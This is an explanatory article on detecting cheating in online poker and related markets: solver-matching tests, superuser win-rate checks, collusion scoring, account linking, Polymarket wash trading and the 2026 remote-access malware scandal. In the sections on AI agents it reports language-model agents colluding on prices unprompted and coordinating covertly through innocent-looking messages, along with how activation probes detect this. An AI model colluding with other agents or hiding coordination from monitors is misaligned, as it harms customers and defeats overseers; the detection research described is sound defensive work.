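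Now suppose people have studied with solvers and learned to bet 62 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives 0.0008 nats per decision, so reaching 6.9 nats takes about 8,200 decisions in that spot instead of 66, and few players will ever face that many.

If the site kept comparing everyone with the old population, who bet 80 per cent of the time, it would wrongly flag players who have studied. An honest player who has learned to bet 62 per cent of the time would average 0.085 nats of evidence for solver use per decision, four-fifths of what a real solver user produces. After about 80 decisions, that player's choices would be 1,000 times more probable under the solver's strategy than under the old population's. Comparing players with the current population instead would require an impractical amount of evidence.

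The test may still work in situations where study has not brought human play close to the solver's. Nobody can memorise a solver's answer for every combination of cards and bet sizes, and rare situations late in a hand are the hardest to learn. People also struggle to randomise. A player may remember that a hand is "mostly a bet" and bet it every time, whereas the solver would check it four times in ten. A site that knows everyone's private cards can look for this, but it has little to measure if a cheat asks for help with only a few expensive decisions.

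In September 2020, GGPoker, a large poker site, described a process that seems to allow for players who resemble solvers without using one. The site first establishes whether an account has played like a solver, then looks at other factors to decide whether the player had help during the hand, according to *GGPoker Responds to Cheating Scandal With Bans and Warnings* (2020). It had just banned 40 accounts for real-time assistance (RTA), confiscated $1,175,305 from 13 of them and warned the owners of 40 more. Barry Carter of PokerStrategy worried that some of the best high-stakes players were already so close to solver play that a crude system would flag them. GGPoker insisted that RTA was detectable but published no error rates. Its detection probably relies heavily on the second step.

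The case behind that announcement came to light when the former roommates of Fedor Kruse, a German player, accused him of running a solver on one computer while he played on another. He had risen from $0.50/$1 games to some of the highest stakes online in less than a year, which was suspicious, but the roommates also had screenshots of conversations in which he promised to play without the solver.

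GTO Wizard, whose poker program was the opponent in the language-model tests, has more direct evidence. Its solver is an online service, so the company knows what its customers look up and when. Card Player's *New World Series Of Poker Ownership Could Ban Online Cheats* explains that in September 2023 GTO Wizard released a fair-play check, which lets players find out whether someone looked up a particular spot around the time of the suspected cheating. GGPoker blocked 31 accounts in 2025 after consulting the company. Card Player infers that the offence was probably RTA.

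Such a check looks for a request that matches a player's exact situation while the player is still thinking, however well the player plays. A match is unlikely to be a coincidence, because there are 22,100 possible flops and a lookup also includes the betting that led to the decision. Honest students shouldn't trigger the check if they wait until after the hand to study it. But GTO Wizard can search only its own records, which wouldn't include a solver running on a private second computer, as in the accusation against Kruse.

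Tests of how closely a player matches a solver also miss weak bots. In 2011 Darse Billings, a consultant to PokerStars and Full Tilt, told Dance that more than 90 per cent of bots were losing money. The 2010 ring was profitable, but its accounts played much more like one another than like a solver. They tended to give up after a failed bluff, a flaw that a good opponent could exploit.

### Results too good for the available information

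A superuser is a cheat who can see opponents' private cards. *Superuser Scandal* (Richards, 2026) reports that the attackers in a scandal that broke in September 2026 could do this after gaining access to victims' screens. A superuser may play like a human and nothing like a solver, but should win at a rate that no honest player could sustain.

In *Probabilistic Approaches to Cheating Detection in Online Games*, Chapel, Botvich and Malone (2010) proposed detecting cheats by looking for results that are better than expected. They said the main difficulty is knowing what to expect. Potter van Loon and colleagues partly answer that question for poker. They ranked players who had played at least 1,000 hands by their results over six months, then followed them for another six. Across all the hands they played in the second period, the top tenth from the first won 5.1 big blinds per 100 hands,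 before the rake. But the correlation between individual players' ranks in the two periods was only about 0.1, because many players had short records that luck could easily distort.

The size of that distortion is easy to estimate. In no-limit hold'em, the standard deviation of a player's result over 100 hands might typically be about 90 big blinds. After 10,000 hands, or 100 such blocks, the average has a standard error of 90 ÷ √100 = 9 big blinds per 100 hands. A strong professional with a true win rate of 5 big blinds per 100 hands could therefore easily record anything from a loss of 13 to a win of 23.

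A recorded win rate of 40 would be nearly four standard errors above the professional's true rate, and luck would produce it about once in 20,000 such records. A site that checked 100,000 accounts of similar length would therefore find about five professionals who were just lucky. Potter van Loon and colleagues estimated that skill outweighs chance after about 1,500 hands, which is enough to show that poker rewards skill but far too few to prove cheating from winnings alone. A superuser may also leave before building up a long record. One victim of the 2026 attackers told a Spanish poker site that he had lost $60,000 in 15 minutes.

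A better test uses a player's decisions instead of their winnings. An honest player can react to the bets, the shared cards and their own cards, but not to the opponent's private cards. Across similar situations in which an honest player faces a large final bet, they should call about as often when the opponent is bluffing as when the opponent has a very strong hand. A superuser calls the bluffs and folds to the strong hands. The site has a record of both players' cards, so it can measure this difference directly.

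This takes far fewer hands, because it removes most of the luck of the deal. If a good player gets close decisions of this kind right 60 per cent of the time, the probability of getting 30 in a row right is 0.6³⁰, or about one in 4.5 million. A careful superuser can fold a few winning hands on purpose to look normal, but each fold gives back some of the stolen money.

GGPoker announced its Win-Rate Anomaly Detection system on 15 October 2026, according to Patrickson (2026) in *GGPoker Third-Party Software Ban*. Patrickson describes it as flagging players whose decisions are right far too often against cards they shouldn't be able to see, rather than checking winnings as its name suggests. In the same month, the company AceGuardian released open-source code that searches hands for superusers, according to PokerNews' *New Open-Source Superuser Detection Software Released to the Public* (2026).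 Players can in principle run such code themselves, but their own records include an opponent's cards only if the hand reached a showdown or the opponent chose to show them.

An ordinary bot passes this test easily, however well it plays, because it can't see its opponents' cards.

### A project that combined the evidence

Each of these tests misses something, so it makes sense to combine them with each other and with the behavioural signals. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (Arpteg, Brinne and colleagues, 2018) describes how a poker company tried this in Project BOT, which aimed to identify bots and lock their accounts quickly.

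The data included statistics on each player's actions, given what that player could see at the time. The team added internet addresses, hardware fingerprints, and measurements of clicking and timing. Two or three consultants built the models with one or two of the company's own experts. The results were promising, but the company cancelled the project because nobody could predict how effective the final product would be.

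The case shows that a system combining signals can be hard to justify to the people paying for it. It isn't evidence that such systems fail, because Arpteg and colleagues don't report any accuracy figures. The researchers also point out that developers can't know how well a machine-learning system will perform until they have trained and tested it, and that a large neural network's output is hard to explain. A poker site needs reasons it can defend when it takes someone's balance, and "these ten accounts changed stakes together" is easier to defend than a neural network's score.

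### The hand history of an AI agent

An AI agent's closest equivalent to a hand history is the ordered record of what it did on a website: its searches, the results it opened, when it went back, the filters it set and what it bought. A shop can log all of this, but the record is harder to interpret than a poker hand because the shop doesn't know what the user asked for. In poker everyone wants to win chips, but a visitor who clicks on the most expensive sofa first may be rich or just curious.

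Such records can still help to identify the language model behind an agent. When Lugoloobi and colleagues retrained their classifier on sessions with random delays, it relied more on what the agents did, such as how widely their clicks were scattered, what share of clicks landed on links and which keys they pressed. Similarly, varying a poker bot's pauses does not change its betting frequencies.

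Their classifier improved as the record grew. They measured it with macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the 14 models. Guessing would score about 0.07.

| Events observed | Macro-F1, average of four sets of tasks |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.72 |
| Whole session | 0.75 |

A record of 100 clicks, key presses and scrolls is very small by poker standards, where 100 hands are almost useless for profiling a player. Many visits to an online shop will produce even fewer actions.

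The signature also depended on the instructions. When the researchers gave every model the same fixed browsing procedure in one of the shopping tests, the existing classifier's score fell from 0.92 to 0.44. Retraining on sessions with that procedure raised it to 0.96. A website's detector therefore can't learn a model's style just once, because the model may behave differently for a user who asks for "the cheapest kettle" than for one who sends a page of shopping rules.

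A classifier could also mistake a newly released model for one it was trained on, until the site has collected examples of the new model. Lugoloobi and colleagues removed one model at a time from the training data and tested whether the classifier could recognise it as unfamiliar. On their measure, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most models scored above 0.6, and the best result was 0.84 for GPT-5.4. Seed-2.0-Lite, which was the easiest to recognise when included in the training data, scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks when left out. The classifier tended to mistake it for one of the models in the training data.

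All of this assumes that the site already knows the visitor is an agent. The researchers didn't include human sessions in their data, so a score of 96 per cent for recognising a model doesn't measure how often the classifier would mistake a person for an agent. They regard the result mainly as a security risk to the agents' users, since a hostile site that identifies the model can choose an attack known to work against it. A site could also use the method to block one company's model while admitting another's.

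The three poker tests don't work equally well on websites. Comparing accounts works on any site that keeps records. Measuring closeness to best play mostly doesn't work, because few websites have anything like a solver. A version of the superuser test is possible when a page's code includes text that the screen doesn't show. A sighted person using the page normally can't respond to that text, so a visitor who does has probably read the code. But one of the two browser-control programs that Lugoloobi and colleagues used shows the model only a picture of the page, so an agent using it would see no more than a person does. A blind visitor's screen reader may also read the hidden text aloud if the page's author has been careless.

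### One model behind many users

Language models could leave detectable patterns in their decisions as well as in their clicks. GPT-5.3, for example, has a habit of mistaking unsuited cards for suited ones. Few regular human players do this, so poker accounts that did would have an unusual fault in common, even if their overall statistics differed.

The same reasoning applies to a survey. Suppose two people who answer 40 multiple-choice questions typically agree on 18 of them, while two runs of one language model agree on 34. A researcher who compared every pair of respondents would find a tight group of model-written questionnaires, much as PokerTableRatings found its ten accounts. In an experiment where participants divide money, the group might all offer the same split and give similar reasons. In a market, the accounts might buy and sell the same shares after the same news.

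Whether real groups would be this tight depends on how much the agents' instructions differ. A model told to answer as a retired farmer and then as a student may give two quite different sets of answers. An operator disguising a bot farm has good reason to vary the instructions this way, while an honest user who asks an assistant to fill in a form probably won't. Similarity tests may therefore find honest users' agents more easily than the bot farm's.

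They may also put those honest users in the wrong category. In 2010, the alternative to a bot ring was that ten people had independently arrived at almost the same 28 statistics, which was barely credible. Today the alternative is that 200 customers use the same popular assistant, which is very plausible and would produce nearly as much similarity as a single operator with 200 accounts. Because the observed similarity is about equally probable under both explanations, the log-likelihood ratio is close to zero, and the similarity is almost no evidence for a single operator. The 400 banned customers of Shanky Technologies were an early example of this ambiguity, on a much smaller scale than a popular AI agent with millions of users.

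How much the confusion matters depends on what the site is trying to protect. A survey researcher who wants human opinions can discard all 200 questionnaires without finding out who sent them. A shop that limits a product to one per customer needs to know whether the 200 buyers are real, because it could otherwise refuse 200 legitimate orders. A market regulator has a similar problem with identical trades, which might come from one manipulator or from many people who got the same advice.

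To separate the two cases, a site has to look for similarities that a shared model wouldn't cause. The accounts in the 2010 ring changed stakes together while they were winning, and nothing in the cards they were dealt required it. Similarly, 200 agents may choose the same kettle because they run on the same model, but that doesn't explain why their accounts all opened on the same afternoon and send everything they buy to one address.

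## Collusion and groups of linked accounts

Collusion is secret cooperation between players who are supposed to compete. It doesn't require software. Partners don't have to play alike either, so a search for accounts with similar statistics can miss them. Poker sites have to look at how players treat each other during a hand and at what connects their accounts outside the game.

### Shared cards, soft play and chip dumping

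Partners can share their hidden cards over the phone, or one person can play both seats. Suppose a player holds two hearts and the flop brings two more. Nine hearts remain among the 47 cards the player can't see, so the next card completes a flush 19.1 per cent of the time. Calling $20 to win a $90 pot breaks even at 20 ÷ 110, or 18.2 per cent (ignoring later betting), so an honest player calls. Someone who knows that a partner folded two hearts has only 7 chances in 45, or 15.6 per cent, and folds. Each of these folds saves very little money, but such decisions come up very often.

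Soft play means going easy on a partner, for example by checking a strong hand that the player would bet against anyone else. *Collusion Detection in Team-Based Multiplayer Games* (Greige, De Mesentier Silva and colleagues, 2022) describes a video-game equivalent, in which rival teams stood close together without fighting and attacked everyone else so that they could finish first and second.

Chip dumping means losing on purpose to move money to another account. The loser might call a large bet with a worthless hand.

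Partners can also pressure a third player into folding. One raises and the other raises again, whatever cards they hold. The third player folds more often because staying in now means paying for two raises.

Each colluding account can look normal on its own. Suppose a player bets strong hands on the river 70 per cent of the time against strangers but 20 per cent of the time against a partner, who is the opponent in 2 per cent of such hands. The player's overall frequency is 0.98 × 70 + 0.02 × 20 = 69 per cent, and no reviewer would notice the one-point difference. One terrible call among thousands of hands also looks like an ordinary mistake. The site can see the pattern only by comparing how the player treats one opponent with how the player treats the rest.

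### Measuring what one player does for another

Collusion is meant to benefit the partners at other players' expense. *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) describes a way to measure that benefit, however the partners produce it. Rules written for each known trick could miss new ones that colluders invent.

At every point in a hand, a program estimates how much each player can expect to win or lose by the end if everyone plays on with a fixed reference strategy. The estimate uses all the private cards, which the site has in its hand histories. Whenever someone acts, the program compares the estimates before and after. The effect of player k on player j in one hand is:

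C(j, k) = sum over k's actions of (j's expected result after the action − j's expected result before it)

For example, A has raised with a good hand, and B, who has a bad one, raises again. The figures are in big blinds.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected result before B's raise | +4 | −3 | −1 |
| Expected result after B's raise | +7 | −5 | −2 |
| Effect of the raise | +3 | −2 | −1 |

The effects add up to zero because, before the rake, one player's gain is another's loss. B's raise costs B 2 but gives A 3, so if A and B are partners, they have taken 1 from C. A bad player could make the same raise by mistake, so the site averages the effects over all the hands these three players have played together.

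Mazrooei and colleagues give an example of a complete table. Each column shows whose actions caused the effect, and each row shows who gained or lost. (They print +2 for C's effect on A, but their totals require +1.)

| Effect on | A's actions | B's actions | C's actions | Luck of the cards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | +13 | +1 | −20 | −9 |
| B | +8 | −6 | +2 | −25 | −21 |
| C | −5 | −7 | −3 | +45 | +30 |

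With the luck of the cards removed, the table shows A and B helping each other and hurting C. C won through luck while the other two lost, so anyone who looked only at winnings would have suspected C.

The researchers use the table to calculate two scores for each pair. The total impact score adds up the two players' effects on themselves and each other. For A and B, it is −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = +12. The marginal impact score measures how much more each player's actions help the partner than they help the third player. A's actions were worth 8 to B and −5 to C, a difference of 13. B's were worth 13 to A and −7 to C, a difference of 20. The score is the sum of these differences, +33.

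| Pair | Total impact | Marginal impact |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | +12 | +33 |
| A and C | −10 | −14 |
| B and C | −14 | −19 |

A site probably needs both the total impact and marginal impact scores. If A dumps 100 chips to B, the total impact is −100 + 100 = 0, so that score misses pure chip dumping, but the marginal impact is +100.

The site then calculates the scores for every pair of players and ranks the pairs by how far their scores differ from those of ordinary pairs. Investigators start at the top of the list.

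### Two real pairs among 91

Mazrooei and colleagues knew of no suitable collection of human hands with known colluders, so they tested the method on 14 programs playing a shortened form of three-player limit hold'em. They trained two pairs, one strong and one weak, to value a partner's winnings at 90 per cent of their own. This collusion was worth an average of 5.3 big blinds per 100 hands, about as much as a strong professional wins. Four other programs each consistently favoured the player on one side, left or right, to represent poor players whose mistakes happen to help somebody.

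Every possible trio of programs played a million hands. Of the 91 pairs, the two colluding pairs ranked in the top four on both scores, with either of two reference strategies. The weak colluders lost money overall, only slightly more slowly than other weak programs, so a search for big winners would have missed them.

The accidental colluders filled the rest of the top four, and one such pair ranked first on marginal impact. The method can't distinguish a colluding partner from a poor player whose mistakes keep helping the same opponent. Mazrooei and colleagues present it as a way to decide whom to investigate and say it can't establish that two particular players are colluding.

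It also needs a lot of data. The colluders still stood out with only 100,000 hands per trio, which the researchers compare with the 400,000 hands a year that some professionals play. But each pair played with 12 different third players, so the test used about 1.2 million hands per pair. A professional would need three years to play that many, even with the same partner at the table for every hand. Real colluders could stop or change accounts well before then.

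The experiment also left out card sharing, which Mazrooei and colleagues classify as cheating because it uses information that the rules don't give the player. They expect that their method could detect it too.

Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, use mutual information instead of estimating the value of each hand. Mutual information measures how much one player's action reveals about another's. In rock paper scissors, it is zero if two players choose independently. If one player's choice always reveals the other's, and all three choices are equally common, it is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. They detected varying degrees of collusion in repeated rock paper scissors and extended the method to poker. Honest poker players' actions are also related, because a raise makes everyone else more likely to fold. A site would therefore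 have to compare each pair's mutual information with that of ordinary pairs.

### Linking accounts

A site can often find colluding accounts faster by using records from outside the game. It can treat accounts as points in a network and connect any two that share a device, an internet address or a payment method. It can then look for groups of accounts with many connections to each other and few to the rest of the network.

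A connection between accounts is stronger evidence if it is rare. Thousands of students may use one university's internet address, and a couple may share a laptop. It is much harder to explain why two supposed strangers withdraw their winnings to the same bank account.

*The Signal Credibility Index for Prediction Markets* (2026) applies the same reasoning to cryptocurrency accounts, or wallets. It recommends grouping wallets that received their first deposit from the same source, after excluding the wallets of known exchanges, which send money to many unrelated customers. It also groups wallets that trade in the same direction in more than half of all time intervals over 30 days. These steps are only partial, and they cannot establish who owns the wallets without identity records.

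Seating is another clue, because partners have to be at the same table to help each other. But good players also keep ending up at the same tables because they look for weak opponents, so frequent meetings are weaker evidence of collusion than they would be if players chose tables at random. If two players each chose at random among 200 tables at one stake, they would meet about twice in 400 sessions, and 40 meetings would look very suspicious.

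The video-game study shows that calculations based on random chance can mislead. Greige and colleagues calculated that if 20 teams finished in random order, any two would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of both finishing in the top ten, one place apart, in three of five matches. Yet about 6 per cent of the pairs of opponents in one of their datasets finished in the top ten with an average gap of two places or less. The second condition is looser, but skill probably explains much of the difference, since strong teams tend to survive until the end.

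They therefore combined finishing places with other clues, such as how close together the opponents started, whether they had also been teammates and how many matches in a row they had shared. The company behind the game had confirmed fewer than 100 colluders, too few to train a classifier, so the researchers used an algorithm that picks out unusual pairs. The game's designers then decide what to do about those pairs.

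With these methods, a bot farm is often easier to find as a group than one account at a time. Its operator can rent accounts from real people, so that each has its own name and bank card, but still has to pay the owners and collect the winnings. One shared payment can connect two accounts that otherwise look unrelated. The operator may also keep the bots at separate tables so that they don't win money from each other, but it can look odd when accounts play the same stake at the same hours for months and never meet.

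The site can also add up weak evidence across a group. Suppose each of 20 accounts shows a sign of automation that is 2.7 times as likely for a bot as for a person. That is 1 nat of evidence per account, far too little to justify closing any of them. If the site has linked the accounts using other evidence, the total is 20 nats, and the shared sign is about 485 million times as likely for 20 bots as for 20 separate people. But one person could be playing all 20 accounts by hand, and a single odd habit would then show up 20 times.

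### One player with 50 accounts

A British case shows that one person can cheat with many accounts without using a bot. Darren Woods, a professional who won a World Series of Poker event in 2011, created 50 accounts under false identities and played several hands at once at the same table. He did this from 2007 to 2012 and used private networks to hide the connections between the accounts, according to Card Player's *World Series Of Poker Bracelet Winner Jailed For Cheating At Online Poker*. One of the sites he cheated was 888, which had once sponsored him.

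Other players were the first to suspect Woods, because they thought his win rate was too high to be honest. He at first denied 13 fraud charges, then pleaded guilty to nine. His father admitted helping him launder £230,000. The judge told Woods that his opponents stood to lose money because he had used undisclosed identities to rig the odds in his favour.

The court sentenced him to 15 months in prison and ordered him to repay £1 million, or serve another six years. Britain's regulator, the Gambling Commission, believed this was the first such prosecution of an online poker player (*Prison for online poker cheat ordered to pay back £1m*, 2015).

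### Wash trading at Polymarket

Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A public record lists every trade and the two wallets involved, so outsiders can study groups of accounts, which only the site could do in online poker.

In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for people who traded with themselves or with partners to make a market seem busier. During the period they studied, Polymarket didn't check identities, so one person could open thousands of wallets. It also charged no trading fees, so partners could trade back and forth all day for almost nothing, whereas a poker site takes a rake from the pots that partners pass between them. Polymarket traders also had a possible motive, because users expected the company to give away a new cryptocurrency token and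 to reward past trading.

The researchers gave each wallet a starting score between 0 and 1, equal to the share of its trading in markets where it had closed out a position at least once. This alone proves nothing, since honest traders also sell what they have bought. The next step took account of whom the wallet traded with:

new score = ½ × (starting score + average score of trading partners, weighted by volume)

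They repeated this calculation until the scores settled. Two wallets that start at 1 and trade only with each other stay at 1. A wash trader who does a tenth of their business with outsiders scoring 0.4 ends up at about 0.95. An honest professional who constantly buys and sells also starts at 1, but falls to 0.65 if their customers average 0.3.

Finally, for each market, the researchers chose the threshold between 0.8 and 0.99 that best separated a group trading mostly within itself from everyone else. They flagged a trade only if both wallets exceeded the threshold. If no threshold separated the groups cleanly, they flagged nothing, as happened in the three largest markets, all on the 2024 US presidential election.

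The method flagged about 24 per cent of all trading from November 2022 to October 2025. The weekly share peaked at nearly 60 per cent in December 2024, fell below 5 per cent by May 2025 and rose again to about 20 per cent in early October. Over the whole period, the method flagged 45 per cent of trading in sports markets and 3 per cent in cryptocurrency markets. These shares are based on the number of contracts traded, so a contract worth a tenth of a cent counts as much as one worth 90 cents. They also depend on the threshold. With a single threshold for every market, the overall share would be 29 per cent at 0.9 and 18 per cent at 0.99.

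Sirolly and colleagues had no list of confirmed wash traders to check their method against, so they also identified groups in other ways, such as direct transfers of money, similar names and wallets opened at the same time. One wallet had sent about $5,000 to each of six others within four hours. The network that grew from them had 1,028 wallets, which together traded $407 million and lost $511. The method flagged 99.9 per cent of the trading within that network, but it did much worse on some other groups.

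| Group, as the researchers labelled it | Wallets | Combined profit or loss | Share of trading inside the group | Share of that trading flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAY | 200 | −$58 | 99.8% | 100% |
| Lander | 109,142 | −$64,160 | 94.1% | 93.3% |
| Fantasy | 514 | +$1,347 | 99.8% | 94.4% |
| TwoTrade | 890 | +$1,469 | 99.8% | 8.7% |
| monasa | 1,816 | −$2,419 | 95.1% | 0% |

In the Fantasy group, two wallets sometimes took opposite sides of a bet and held their positions until the result. One made a large profit and the other lost the same amount, much as in chip dumping. The average wallet in the group won or lost $17,134, so each looked like a serious gambler, but together they took almost no risk.

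The central wallet of the monasa group held at least 3,000 contracts throughout several hours of back-and-forth trading, then sold them over nine days. The method flagged none of the trading inside the group, but 1,811 of the central wallet's trading partners were created within 18 minutes of one another. The researchers expect wash traders to adapt if an exchange adopts their method, and suggest creation times as an alternative starting score.

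Simpler tests can miss even more. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) excludes buyers whose trading is concentrated among a few partners. Its index squares each partner's share of a buyer's trading and adds up the results. The cut-off is 0.5, the value for someone who trades equally with two partners. A buyer who traded equally with 1,811 partners would have an index of about 0.0006 and would not be excluded.

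Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, counted only the most direct patterns of wash trading, such as two wallets trading and then reversing the trade. In 600 markets in February and March 2026, the typical market had a wash share of 1 per cent, and the highest had 22 per cent. He treats these figures as a lower bound. Sirolly and colleagues found wash trading in fewer than a tenth of markets, so their typical market had none, and the two estimates conflict less than they seem to.

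Polymarket lets software trade, so detecting bots there would not have been enough to identify collusion. According to Bitquery's *How much of Polymarket is bots?*, about 0.5% of wallets trade around the clock, and they place more than 60% of trades. Many of these wallets may belong to honest automated traders, so whom a wallet trades with is more useful evidence of collusion than whether it trades at all hours.

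### AI agents that collude

Language models can reach a collusive result without being told to collude. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Fish and colleagues in which language models given no such instruction settled on prices above the competitive level. Economists had already found the same behaviour in simpler learning programs.

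Agents can also cooperate secretly while their messages look innocent, so Rose and colleagues examined activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. They trained probes, simple classifiers that turn an agent's activations into a suspicion score, and then combined the scores of all the agents in a group.

Combining the scores is difficult because nobody knows in advance which agents are colluding. Ten agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more. The highest scores matter most if only two agents are colluding, but a weak signal spread over eight agents may show up only when all the scores are added together. Rose and colleagues found that no single way of combining the scores was best for every task.

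The researchers trained the probes on committee discussions in which they had told some agents to collude, then tested them on other tasks. One was blackjack, where a card-counting team tracked which cards had gone, to know when the remaining ones favoured the players, and shared this through signals everyone at the table could see. Language models that read the transcripts couldn't tell the colluding games from honest ones without examples. Even with examples from the probes' training data, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20.

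For each of the four models tested, the best probe method scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on the blackjack task. The score is the probability that the method rates a random colluding game as more suspicious than a random honest one. This is impressive because the probes were trained on committee meetings, with no blackjack games.

But the researchers had told these agents to collude. They also tried environments in which collusion arose by itself, including one where the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. There the probes transferred only partly. A poker site or online shop can't see the activations of a visitor's agent, so the company that runs the model, which can see them, would have to do this kind of monitoring.

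### Cooperation without an agreement

The iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game that two players repeat many times, shows how collusion can arise without any agreement. For example, two shops might each choose a high or a low price every day. If both choose high, each earns 3. If both choose low, each earns 1. If only one chooses low, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing.

On any single day, a shop earns more by cutting its price, whatever the other shop does. But suppose each shop starts with a high price and then copies the other's previous price, a strategy called tit for tat. Both prices stay high, and each shop earns 600 over 200 days, compared with 200 if both had always charged low prices. Customers pay as much as if the shops had agreed to keep prices high, even though the shops exchanged no messages and made no promises.

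In *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Slany and Kienreich describe how hard it was to recognise collusion in competitions for programs that play this game. They had entered colluding teams themselves in 2004 and 2005. Programs called "hitmen" recognised their team's "godfather" by its opening moves, then let it exploit them while they harmed the other players. A godfather with 20 hitmen won the main league in 2005.

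Another league that year allowed only individual programs, and Slany and Kienreich's entry came a close second. Some of the lowest-placed programs seemed to be sacrificing themselves for the winner, just as hitmen would. But the same programs had also sacrificed themselves for Slany and Kienreich's entry, which the two knew had no hitmen. Both leading programs occasionally offered peace to escape rounds of mutual punishment, and these offers had apparently triggered the sacrifices.

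They concluded that in such cases "collusion as a concept is essentially undetectable". They also argue that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no program could give the right answer for every possible set of strategies. Detection may still work in practice, because a site only needs a method that works on its own players, and Mazrooei and colleagues' scores ranked the real colluders near the top. But their accidental colluders scored just as high, so the same difficulty arose in a poker game.

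Agents that share a model make the problem worse, since two sellers may raise their prices together just because they use the same assistant. A regulator could test for special treatment by checking whether each agent responds differently to an unfamiliar seller that makes the same offers. A difference may mean that the agent is favouring a partner. Without one, an agreement between the two sellers is less likely, but customers may still pay too much, because an agent that cooperates with every rival that cooperates back would also pass this test.

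In poker, investigators can look for money that changes hands after the game, since a player who deliberately loses to a partner usually wants a share of the winnings. Two pricing agents that collude don't require such payments, because each seller collects the higher price directly from its own customers.

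## Inspecting the device and the software it runs

Many people play online poker through a program called the client, which they download from the site. The client runs on the player's computer, so it can look directly for the software that a bot or a cheat needs, and the site doesn't have to infer from months of play that someone is using it.

### What a poker client can see

An ordinary desktop program can usually list the other running programs and their window titles. A poker client can compare both with a list of banned programs. It can also record when the player switches to another window, and on some systems it can tell whether a click came from a mouse or from software. A web page can do very little of this, because the browser isolates each page from the rest of the computer. The page can detect whether its own tab is visible, but not whether a solver is open beside it.

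Lists of banned programs work best against popular products, because thousands of customers run the same program. They don't help against a bot that somebody wrote for private use.

The client can also make the table harder for software to read. Moving the buttons or redrawing the cards would have stopped a screen-scraping bot like WinHoldEm until its developer updated it, but an AI agent may well cope with the new layout.

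Blocking screenshots is more general. An operating system normally lets one program capture another's window. If the client marks its tables as protected, the capture comes out blank, but the player still sees the cards. ACR Poker announced in October 2026 that its version, ScreenShield, would be on by default from 4 November. It covers only certain methods of capture, and players can turn it off.

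None of these measures can detect software on a second machine. A player can point a camera at the monitor, or enter the hand into a solver on a laptop, and the computer running the client will show no sign of it. Fedor Kruse's roommates accused him of using a second computer in this way. The site also relies on reports from the player's own machine, and a skilled player can alter the software to send false ones. A scan that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of honest play, although one that finds a banned program is good evidence that the program is there.

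Inspection also has a downside for honest players. Window titles can reveal which bank or clinic a player uses, and remote-access software on the computer may belong to the player's employer.

### The 2026 superuser scandal

In the 2026 superuser scandal, the incriminating software was on the victims' computers, not the cheat's. It stayed hidden for months, even though the victims would have wanted it found.

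The attacker reached victims through table managers, which help people play several tables at once. *GGPoker's Dec. 1 third-party tool ban arrives* (Miller, 2026) reports that the developer of one such tool, Jurojin, said an attacker sometimes replaced the update sent to one group of users with a tampered version from June 2025 to January 2026. The attacker used such tools to install MeshAgent, a program for viewing and controlling a computer remotely, and could then join a victim's table and see the victim's cards. *Malware in Jurojin and IntuitiveTables Updates Exposed High-Stakes Hole Cards* (Tupikova, 2026) stresses that the attack did not go through the poker sites' own systems.

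According to Jurojin's statement, which Richards quotes, the same person also targeted a tool called IntuitiveTables and ran fake websites that imitated poker rooms and well-known poker tools. This may explain why a timeline that an anonymous security researcher published goes back to 2024, before the first tampered Jurojin update.

*The cheat in the car* (O'Sullivan, 2026), which summarises a Wired investigation, reports that a professional named Alex found MeshAgent on his computer on 25 September 2026. He was studying his own statistics when a database problem led to a check of the computer. He then reconstructed eleven sessions in which someone had apparently been watching him, and found that he had faced the same opponent in ten of them.

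*Is a New Superuser Targeting High-Stakes Online Poker Players?* (Sofen, 2026) reports that the anonymous researcher made the attack public on 29 September and estimated that it had affected about 30 people, all high-stakes players. Unlike a website, the Winning Poker Network could compile a list of players whose computers met its criteria for remote-access or screen-control software, and it contacted them the same day, according to ACR Poker, which is part of the network.

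Later estimates were higher. According to InternetUA's *Карти на стіл* (2026), Wired put the losses at $1.5 million to $4 million, and the victims probably number in the hundreds. Wired did not name the suspect, because nobody had charged them with a crime.

GGPoker announced its response on 15 October. It had previously allowed a limited set of outside programs that it thought didn't affect how hands are played, but now it banned all third-party poker software, including Jurojin and the popular tracking programs Patrickson lists: PokerTracker 4, Holdem Manager 3 and Hand2Note. General window managers such as Microsoft's PowerToys were still allowed. GGPoker also introduced the win-rate checks described earlier and Screen Guard, which hides its tables and lobby from screenshots, recordings and remote-viewing programs.

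GGPoker's client was to start scanning for the banned programs on 1 December. Players who ignored its warnings risked suspension or a ban, according to USPoker's *GGPoker sets Dec. 1 for ban on PokerTracker 4, Hand2Note* (2026). Miller reported in mid-November that the date had not changed, and that developers could get their tools removed from the warning list only by making them incompatible with GGPoker's network.

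Screen Guard addresses this attack most directly, because the attacker had to see the victim's table. But someone who controls a computer remotely may also be able to turn off its protections, particularly if they have an off switch, as ScreenShield does. The ban stops attackers from using table managers as a route, but not from using fake websites. A scan for listed programs would have found Jurojin on a victim's computer, but also on the computers of everyone who had the clean version.

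A site that permits a helper program also trusts the program's developer to keep its updates secure. Players had installed Jurojin themselves and had an ordinary reason to run it next to a poker table. The attacker sent the tampered package only to some users, so an outsider who downloaded the update to examine it could easily have received a clean copy.

Poker players had faced this problem before. ESET's *The Trojan Games* (2015) describes Odlanor, malware aimed at online poker players. It reached some victims inside poker databases and calculators, then took screenshots of their PokerStars or Full Tilt tables, according to TechRadar's *Poker players are being spied on by money-making malware*. In another case, an attacker apparently installed a spying program from a USB stick. The security company F-Secure said this attack would work against any online poker site it knew of, because the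 attack doesn't require a flaw in the site.

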